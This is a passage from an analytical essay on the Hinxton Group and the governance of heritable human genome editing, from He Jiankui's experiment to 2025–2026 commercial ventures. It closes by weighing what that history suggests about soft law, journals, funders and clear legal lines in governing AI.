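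*Perspectives on Hinxton Human Germline Modification Statement* found that the Hinxton position largely agreed with an earlier paper, which Baltimore and others had published that spring after a meeting in Napa, California. Later documents that resemble the Hinxton statement may therefore have drawn on the Napa paper instead.

Shared membership makes the group's influence even harder to trace. Robin Lovell-Badge sat on the organising committees of all three international summits and on a World Health Organization committee on governing the technology, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Alta Charo, a Hinxton member by 2008, co-chaired the American academies' 2017 report and helped to organise the second summit. The Hinxton steering committee proposed a model regulatory framework in 2015, and the World Health Organization committee published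 a governance framework in 2021. Lovell-Badge may have carried the idea from one to the other, but it is obvious enough that the second committee could have reached it independently. The group probably had more influence by giving future committee members an early chance to work out their views together than through its text.

### Brokowski's count of 61 statements

The field was also crowded. Brokowski coded each of the 61 statements in her review for nine features, such as whether it called for a moratorium or raised safety concerns. For each feature she recorded whether the authors had expressly stated it, expressly denied it, or left it unaddressed or ambiguous. She then sorted the statements by their position on heritable editing:

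| Position on heritable editing | Share of the 61 statements |
|---|---|
| Impermissible at present | 54% |
| Impermissible at present, but expressly open to it under certain conditions | 11% |
| Not addressed, or ambiguous | 30% |
| Open to further exploration | 5% |

The Hinxton Group's main distinction was also common, since by her coding 55 of the 61 statements separated laboratory research from clinical use. Forty-eight encouraged public input, but only five encouraged societal consensus, as the Washington committee did and the Hinxton Group did not.

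The figures count documents rather than independent opinions. Brokowski counted the Hinxton statement and the steering committee's comment in Nature separately and classed the comment as ambiguous, a different category from the statement's, although the eight committee members had endorsed both within ten weeks. Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences and the European Society of Human Genetics also appear more than once. Such a count can show that few bodies wanted heritable editing soon, but it gives a small group's statement the same weight as a national academy's, and it cannot show whether anyone who might edit an embryo paid attention to the documents.

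### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, had edited human embryos and that twins had been born from them. He had used CRISPR to alter CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, and He wanted to make the children resistant. The Hinxton steering committee had discussed this use of genome editing in 2015.

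The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible and criticized its medical justification, design, protection of the people involved and secrecy. The justification was weak because clinics can already wash a father's sperm to prevent him from infecting his child. The experiment also breached the Hinxton conditions for clinical use and the stricter Washington ones. Ethical guidelines issued by two Chinese ministries in 2003 already prohibited it.

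Baltimore, who chaired this summit too, told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community" because of a lack of transparency. He meant that scientists had learned of the experiment only after the twins were born, too late to stop it. But a few foreign scientists had known of the plan, and some had objected in private. The norms were clear enough for them to recognise a breach, but they had no agreed place to report one. The summit organisers then asked for an international registry of planned and ongoing experiments, which neither the Hinxton Group nor the Washington committee had proposed in its statement.

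The Hinxton Group used mild wording and did not call for a moratorium, but stronger wording would probably not have stopped He, who also ignored the Washington committee's much blunter verdict. Journals, the group's preferred means of enforcement, could refuse to publish his results only after the births. Ethical review, which Gyngell and his co-authors had trusted to prevent unsafe work, also failed. According to Zou and colleagues, the institutional ethics committee did not comply with the regulations.

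In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. It convicted him of illegal medical practice, under an article of the criminal law on unlicensed medicine, rather than of editing embryos, because the government's 2003 guidelines carried no specific criminal charge or sentence. The government's own soft law had failed in the same way as the experts'. Unlike the experts, however, the state could use other laws and write new ones. In 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code, and made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. It also set up a national ethics committee and, in 2023, widened the rules on ethical review. Even so, Zou and colleagues find that the responsible agencies have overlapping duties and that none of them leads.

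### Who should decide?

The Hong Kong organisers condemned He's experiment, but said in the same statement that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The pathway would include standards for laboratory evidence and for the accuracy of edits, much like the Hinxton roadmap of 2015. Trials would also require independent oversight, a compelling medical need, the absence of reasonable alternatives and long-term follow-up. The organisers asked for "attention to societal effects" rather than the broad societal consensus that the Washington committee had demanded.

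Critics saw this as a retreat. In the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020), twenty-one academics and campaigners, most of them from outside the laboratory sciences, argued that a small group of scientists and bioethicists had begun to settle how to proceed when the open question was whether to proceed. They said that the responsibility and authority to answer that question could not be "theirs alone". They pointed out that more than 50 countries already had laws against heritable editing and that 29 had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty that prohibits it. Planning for clinical use in those countries means setting aside a decision that legislatures have already made.

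Their second argument was that experts had described the technique misleadingly. Heritable editing lets prospective parents have a genetically related child without a certain condition, but it doesn't treat any existing patient. Nearly all of these parents can already do this by screening IVF embryos. If that is right, the benefit is mostly a wider choice for parents, and scientists have no special competence to weigh it against the danger of a new eugenics. They also doubted that self-regulation could limit editing to preventing disease and keep it from being used to enhance traits.

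Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues (2025) had organised a summit for the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that studies how societies deliberate about the technology. *A Reset for Bioethics* took the criticism further. It called for setting aside an approach that puts science and technology first, and for asking a wider range of questions, including who benefits from innovation and where research should stop. This criticism applies directly to the Hinxton Group, which asked for public debate but had drawn up the research agenda beforehand.

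The critics are also self-selected, and the two sides overlap. Françoise Baylis helped to write the Washington statement, the Geneva Statement and the Global Observatory's statement. Matthew Porteus, a stem cell scientist, helped to organise the Hong Kong summit and also signed the Observatory's statement. But the critics don't need to be more representative than the Hinxton Group to make their case, because they ask for the public to decide and do not claim to decide on its behalf. Their main difficulty is that nobody has yet shown how to turn the global, inclusive and well-funded engagement they want into a decision.

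Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, gave the fullest defence of the opposite view. They examined three ways of stopping or controlling heritable editing and rejected each:

- A moratorium needs an exact scope and either an end date or an event that lifts it. Countries that refuse to join would attract the researchers whom the others turn away.
- National laws differ, are often vague, and are hard to amend once politicians have taken sides. They may fix a half-formed consensus in place.
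- A treaty binds only willing states, which can usually withdraw, and the science may have moved on before they ratify it. The United Nations had already failed to agree on binding rules for human cloning.

They proposed an "informed adaptive consensus" instead, in which scientists, clinicians and others directly involved agree on what is acceptable and revise the agreement as knowledge grows. Journals, funders, universities, companies and clinics would enforce it by withholding publication, money or services. Governments could legislate later, once expert opinion had matured. They considered the idea of broad societal consensus misleading, because poverty and inequality exclude much of the world from the discussion.

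This is close to a theory of what the Hinxton Group had been doing since 2006, although Kaan and colleagues did not include the group among their examples of success. One of those examples, the international standard for clinical trials, began as a consensus guideline. But most technologically advanced countries have since written a version of it into their regulations, so its success also shows how much legal force helps a consensus. Kaan and colleagues are right about exclusion, but a consensus among practitioners excludes far more people than a public debate does.

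A treaty would not necessarily have stopped He, who broke the rules of his own country, and the practitioners' consensus that already existed in 2018 did not stop him either. An example from the United States gives some support to Kaan and colleagues' concern about rigid law. Since 2016 Congress has attached a clause to the Food and Drug Administration's funding bills that bars the agency from accepting any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. As Walters and colleagues explain, the clause was aimed at embryo editing but also blocks mitochondrial replacement, a different technique that Britain allows. Still, it has worked as a restraint. Benjamin Hurlbut, one of the Observatory's organisers, told Undark that it had "held a line" and bought time for debate.

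### Companies and calls for a ban

By 2025 start-ups had replaced isolated scientists as the most likely to attempt heritable editing. Three American companies, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were working towards it or considering it. Fortune (2025) reported that Brian Armstrong, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had invested in Preventive. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio soon closed over money and internal conflict, according to a report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Origin Genomics was testing its methods on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks.

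This weakens Kaan and colleagues' proposal, which relied on companies and clinics as gatekeepers. Some gatekeepers remain, such as the Broad Institute, which forbids licensees of two newer editing methods to use them on the human germline. But Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a speaker at a 2025 conference in Berkeley suggested implanting edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, given enough money. Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States.

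The commercial case also makes it harder to confine the technique to serious disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. Sickle cell disease puts more couples in this position in sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands, but a company charging American prices would struggle to earn enough from them. The speaker in Berkeley therefore told his audience that germline modification was only for enhancement.

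In June 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported changing two sites in the DNA of one-cell human embryos by base editing, which alters single letters without cutting both strands. The team aimed to avoid the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier experiments. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor suggested the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement". If such an agreement existed, it was stricter than the published norms, because the Hinxton Group and the Washington committee had both encouraged embryo research that stops short of pregnancy. Her worry about where the work leads is harder to dismiss. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, supported the research, and a commercial sponsor of that kind makes the Hinxton Group's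 separation of research from reproduction less convincing than it was in 2015.

In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* described the call as significant because the organisations represent major biotechnology companies as well as scientists. The chairman of one of the three, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, had led the first call for a halt in 2015, and its members still had somatic therapies to protect. Smith and Hunt (2026) renewed the call in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, arguing for at least ten years without heritable editing and for a moratorium until governance is in place and society has reached a consensus. The requirement for consensus repeated the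 Washington condition, which was still undefined.

Others want binding rules. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (October 2026) described an article in the medical journal JAMA in which Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by credible international oversight.

*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports a call for rules before the technology moves from research towards clinical use. National policy almost everywhere still opposes heritable editing. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found 70 with policies against it and none that allowed it. South Africa's health department took a more encouraging tone in its May 2024 guidelines.

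The Hinxton Group has issued no known statement since 2015, and its members have taken part in the later debate through other bodies. Lovell-Badge told Undark in 2026 that the technique was not yet safe and effective enough for clinical use, but that it was "definitely getting there".

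## The case as a precedent for AI

Robin Lovell-Badge has also helped bring the history of genome editing into the debate about AI. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, a chapter in a University of Pennsylvania volume on AI and science, he and Baltimore ask what scientists' nonbinding statements can achieve.

### Who uses the genome editing precedent

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge make a modest claim for the 2015 summit statement. It did not stop He Jiankui, but it gave the organisers of the second summit a "guidepost" when news of his work broke. A few of them questioned He, and because the conditions for clinical use were already published, they could quickly agree that he had acted irresponsibly. The 2018 and 2023 summits updated the statement. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts at heritable editing but were "reluctant to credit" the statements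 for that. They conclude that AI may need stricter governance, and that in the meantime leading scientists should propose principles for developing and using AI in research.

The evidence supports the chapter's claims about responding to a breach but, as the chapter acknowledges, shows little about how to prevent one. The chapter's recommendation is also narrow, since principles for research would guide scientists in their own work but would not govern a company that sells AI to the public. The chapter draws on the summit statements and does not name the Hinxton Group, although Lovell-Badge sat on the group's steering committee.

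In the same volume, Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* draws a harsher lesson from history, that researchers' self-policing is never enough. One of its cases is recombinant DNA, the joining of DNA from different organisms. In 1974 Baltimore and other biologists called for a voluntary pause in some of this research, and in 1975 a meeting at Asilomar, California, proposed safety rules. The US National Academy of Sciences had asked the organisers to advise the National Institutes of Health, which turned much of the advice into guidelines for the research it funded. A government agency therefore helped set the rules, although people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

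On the evening those guidelines came out in June 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A review board of local people then met twice a week through the autumn. It called for laboratory inspections and a biohazards committee, which went beyond the federal rules. The city council adopted its ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

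The two chapters agree more than they first appear to, because Baltimore and Lovell-Badge accept that principles may not be enough, but the chapters differ over who should speak first. Cambridge is good evidence that public scrutiny need not ruin a field. However, a city council could inspect the laboratories within its limits, and no council has comparable power over an AI company with customers in many countries.

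No known work on AI cites the Hinxton Group as a precedent. The most likely place to find one is a special issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*, which a team at Arizona State University produced to draw lessons for AI from older technologies. The issue includes an article by Yvonne Stevens on soft law in the life sciences, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021). *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) draws on the life sciences and three other fields. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) also uses genetic engineering, alongside nuclear technology, the internet and encryption.

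Debra Mathews is the most direct personal link between the Hinxton Group and AI. A biography from The Jackson Laboratory lists her as both a member of the Hinxton steering committee and head of ethics and governance at Johns Hopkins' Institute for Assured Autonomy, where she works on autonomous systems. *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies* (Mathews, Fabi and Offodile, 2022) describes a National Academy of Medicine committee that drew up principles for governing new health technologies, partly by reviewing and borrowing from principles already written for AI. The article does not mention the Hinxton Group.

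The committee also differed from the Hinxton Group in including technology investors and others from industry. Such bodies often leave these people out because of conflicts of interest, but the committee included them on the grounds that they understand the incentives that drive innovation.

### How much AI soft law has any enforcement?

AI does not lack statements. The Arizona State team built a database of 634 soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, the team's summary for the OECD's AI website, sorts them by type:

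| Type of programme | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 |
| Principles | 158 |
| Standards | 60 |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 |
| Partnerships | 21 |
| Certification or voluntary programme | 16 |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 |

Most of these AI soft law programmes were meant to influence other organisations as well as the ones that wrote them, as the Hinxton statements were. Governments were behind more than a third. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that only about 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will certainly abandon a programme if they do not think enforcing it is in their interest.

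The share of programmes with independent enforcement is probably below 30 per cent, because the team counted staff training and internal committees as mechanisms, alongside checks by outsiders. The database also records what programmes disclose, not whether anyone complied, and it ends three years before the release of ChatGPT.

Some soft law has since become binding. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the European Union's AI Act of 2024 to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, after a committee had spent years on consultations and non-binding drafts. Johnson and Bowman had thought such a treaty unlikely in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* (2021).

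Pasqua also lists an Italian law in force since October 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and Chinese rules on generative AI. But law has not advanced everywhere. An American executive order of December 2025 is meant to limit what the states may regulate, and India and Australia still rely mainly on voluntary frameworks.

These successes are an uncertain guide to what a group like Hinxton could achieve. The European Commission had appointed the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines, and the Council of Europe's own committee prepared its treaty. The Asilomar organisers also had an agency waiting for their advice. No government had commissioned the 2015 Hinxton statement or promised to act on it.

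### Journals, funders and licences

The Hinxton Group also depended on institutions that scientists and doctors cannot easily avoid. The published work only partly settles whether AI has equivalent institutions. In the comparison below, points without a named source are inferences from the history of the two fields.

The group wanted journal editors to demand declarations from authors. *Soft law 2.0* treats publication in leading journals as an incentive for AI too, and Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, count ethical conditions on publication as a form of soft law. Such conditions can influence university researchers, whose careers depend on papers, but they have much less influence on a company, which can sell access to a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) without publishing a paper about it.

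*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes this role for one of the field's main research conferences. A conference chooses which papers to accept, so it would have much the same power as a journal, and the same difficulty influencing companies that do not need to publish.

Aidinoff and Kaiser describe an early attempt to use journals in this way. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. When some refused, he proposed that journals register papers, so that authors kept the credit, but delay printing them until it was safe. He could not enforce either plan. Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission were becoming scarce, took this as confirming their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take fission seriously. The Hinxton rules would not backfire like this, because they called for more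 disclosure, but they depended just as much on voluntary cooperation.

Funders have less influence over AI than they had over embryo research. In 2015 the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council could attach conditions to much of the work that the Hinxton Group discussed. The leading AI companies raise money from investors and customers, so conditions on public grants mostly affect universities. This difference has narrowed since private investors began backing companies that want to edit embryos. Insurers might have some of the same influence over AI. *Soft law 2.0* suggests that organisations will follow soft law if they need to in order to get insurance, and a company with paying customers has more reason to want insurance than a laboratory does.

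Medical licensing has the weakest counterpart in AI. Kaan and colleagues note that many countries regulate germline editing through the licensing of assisted reproduction, so a clinic that breaks the rules can lose its licence. AI used as a medical device comes under similar regulators, and Johnson and Bowman report that an international forum of device regulators had begun to discuss it by 2021. But the same general-purpose model can answer a medical question, draft a contract or write software, and Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, finds no single body with ultimate authority over AI. Among his examples, China's system is the closest to a licensing regime because it places those who offer generative AI to the public under government oversight.

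Mathews, Fabi and Offodile conclude that a single regulator can no longer oversee health technologies that are also used outside medicine. They imagine a woman whose psychiatrist in Australia treats her depression with a device that passes a weak current through the brain. She moves to the United States, where the treatment is not approved, and buys a similar-looking "wellness aid" online. A schoolboy uses another such device for computer games. Medical regulators oversee the psychiatrist's treatment but largely miss the other two uses. The argument applies more strongly to AI, which has uses in almost every sector.

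### Separating research from use

The Hinxton Group separated research from clinical use at a physical step, the transfer of an embryo to a womb. AI has no such step, since a company can later sell the same model that researchers trained for study, and may need to do little more than give people access. Researchers can copy a model in full, and nobody can recall copies that outsiders have downloaded. Keeping a model inside the company does not prevent its use either, because staff can use it for their own projects, including developing the next model.

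Companies can still limit access to a model and test it before widening that access. This achieves some of what a ban on implantation does, but the company usually decides when testing is complete. A regulator would have to inspect models inside the company to get the same assurance that a fertility regulator gets from controlling embryo transfers.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's history of the lie detector suggests that a rule for one setting may have little effect in others. American courts resisted polygraph evidence from the 1920s, with repeated support from scientists. Yet a 1983 government report estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for employment alone. Aidinoff and Kaiser see the same pattern in facial recognition. Government tests of nearly 200 algorithms found that most produced far more false matches for some groups than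 for others, with over 100 times as many in the worst comparison. Yet police forces across the United States can buy such systems without any regulation or agreed standard.

### Is there a line as clear as pregnancy?

Starting a pregnancy is a single event. Doctors know when they are attempting it, legislators can define it in a sentence, and a court can establish afterwards whether it happened. This is why China could criminalize implanting an edited embryo and the US Congress could block applications to do so.

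The limits that people might set for AI are mostly based on amounts, such as how much computing power went into training, how well a model scores on a test, or how much of its successor it builds. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and developers may find ways to reach the same ability below it. Releasing a model to the public is a definite event, but a limit set at that point comes too late for any danger that arises inside the company before release.

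Bans on particular uses are easier to define. According to Gasser, the Council of Europe's treaty requires members to consider whether high-risk uses need a moratorium or a ban. Only 12 of the 634 programmes in the Arizona State database were voluntary moratoria or bans, so the soft law of that period offered few examples of either.

The clear line did not stop He Jiankui, but it was obvious that he had crossed it. If a statement on AI called for "responsible" development, a breach would be much harder to establish, because an accused company could dispute the meaning of the word as well as the facts.

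### Who has the knowledge and the money

The Hinxton members were well placed to judge embryo editing in 2015 because the Guangzhou team had published its methods and failures, and some members knew the relevant biology as well as anyone. An equivalent group of independent academics would know less about the most capable AI models. Wallach and colleagues write that policymakers lack information or depend on the leading AI companies, which keep much of their work confidential and answer to shareholders. They propose a global observatory to supply independent research.

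Inviting company scientists would fill the gap in knowledge but create a conflict of interest. An AI expert interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* feared putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". A biotechnology researcher in the same study complained instead that scientists did not especially want to govern themselves but could not get anyone else to do it. The Hinxton Group's conflict of interest was milder. Its members valued the research they were assessing, but most did not work for companies whose revenue depended on the group's conclusions.

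AI may be easier to control in one respect, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than He's experiment was. Suppliers could therefore act as gatekeepers. This applies only to part of the problem. Vermeer distinguishes between governing physical and non-physical assets, and AI involves both, since a finished model is a file that people can copy. Biology has a partial precedent in a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order. According to the same interview study, it covers only about 80 per cent of orders, so a determined buyer can look for a supplier outside it.

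### Two appeals from 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds further AI. These employees had inside knowledge that an academic group would lack. They asked for the means to control the speed of development, not for a moratorium.

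The letter cannot compel the government to act or the signatories' employers to slow down. Its strength is that the companies need these employees and cannot easily dismiss them as uninformed. The Hinxton Group asked governments to leave room for research its members wanted to continue, whereas the employees asked for government help in restraining their own industry, which makes their warning harder to explain as self-interest.

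The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, have more direct power. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The companies can keep these promises themselves, and the governments can pass laws requiring them to. The funders and regulators at the Hinxton meeting had only observed.

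The Call binds neither group. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a test is unnecessary. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise of shared alerts is the most useful part, because the scientists who knew of He's plans in 2018 had no agreed place to report them. But alerts shared among the signatories will not cover a model that Google or a Chinese company develops, unless a signatory happens to learn of a problem with it.
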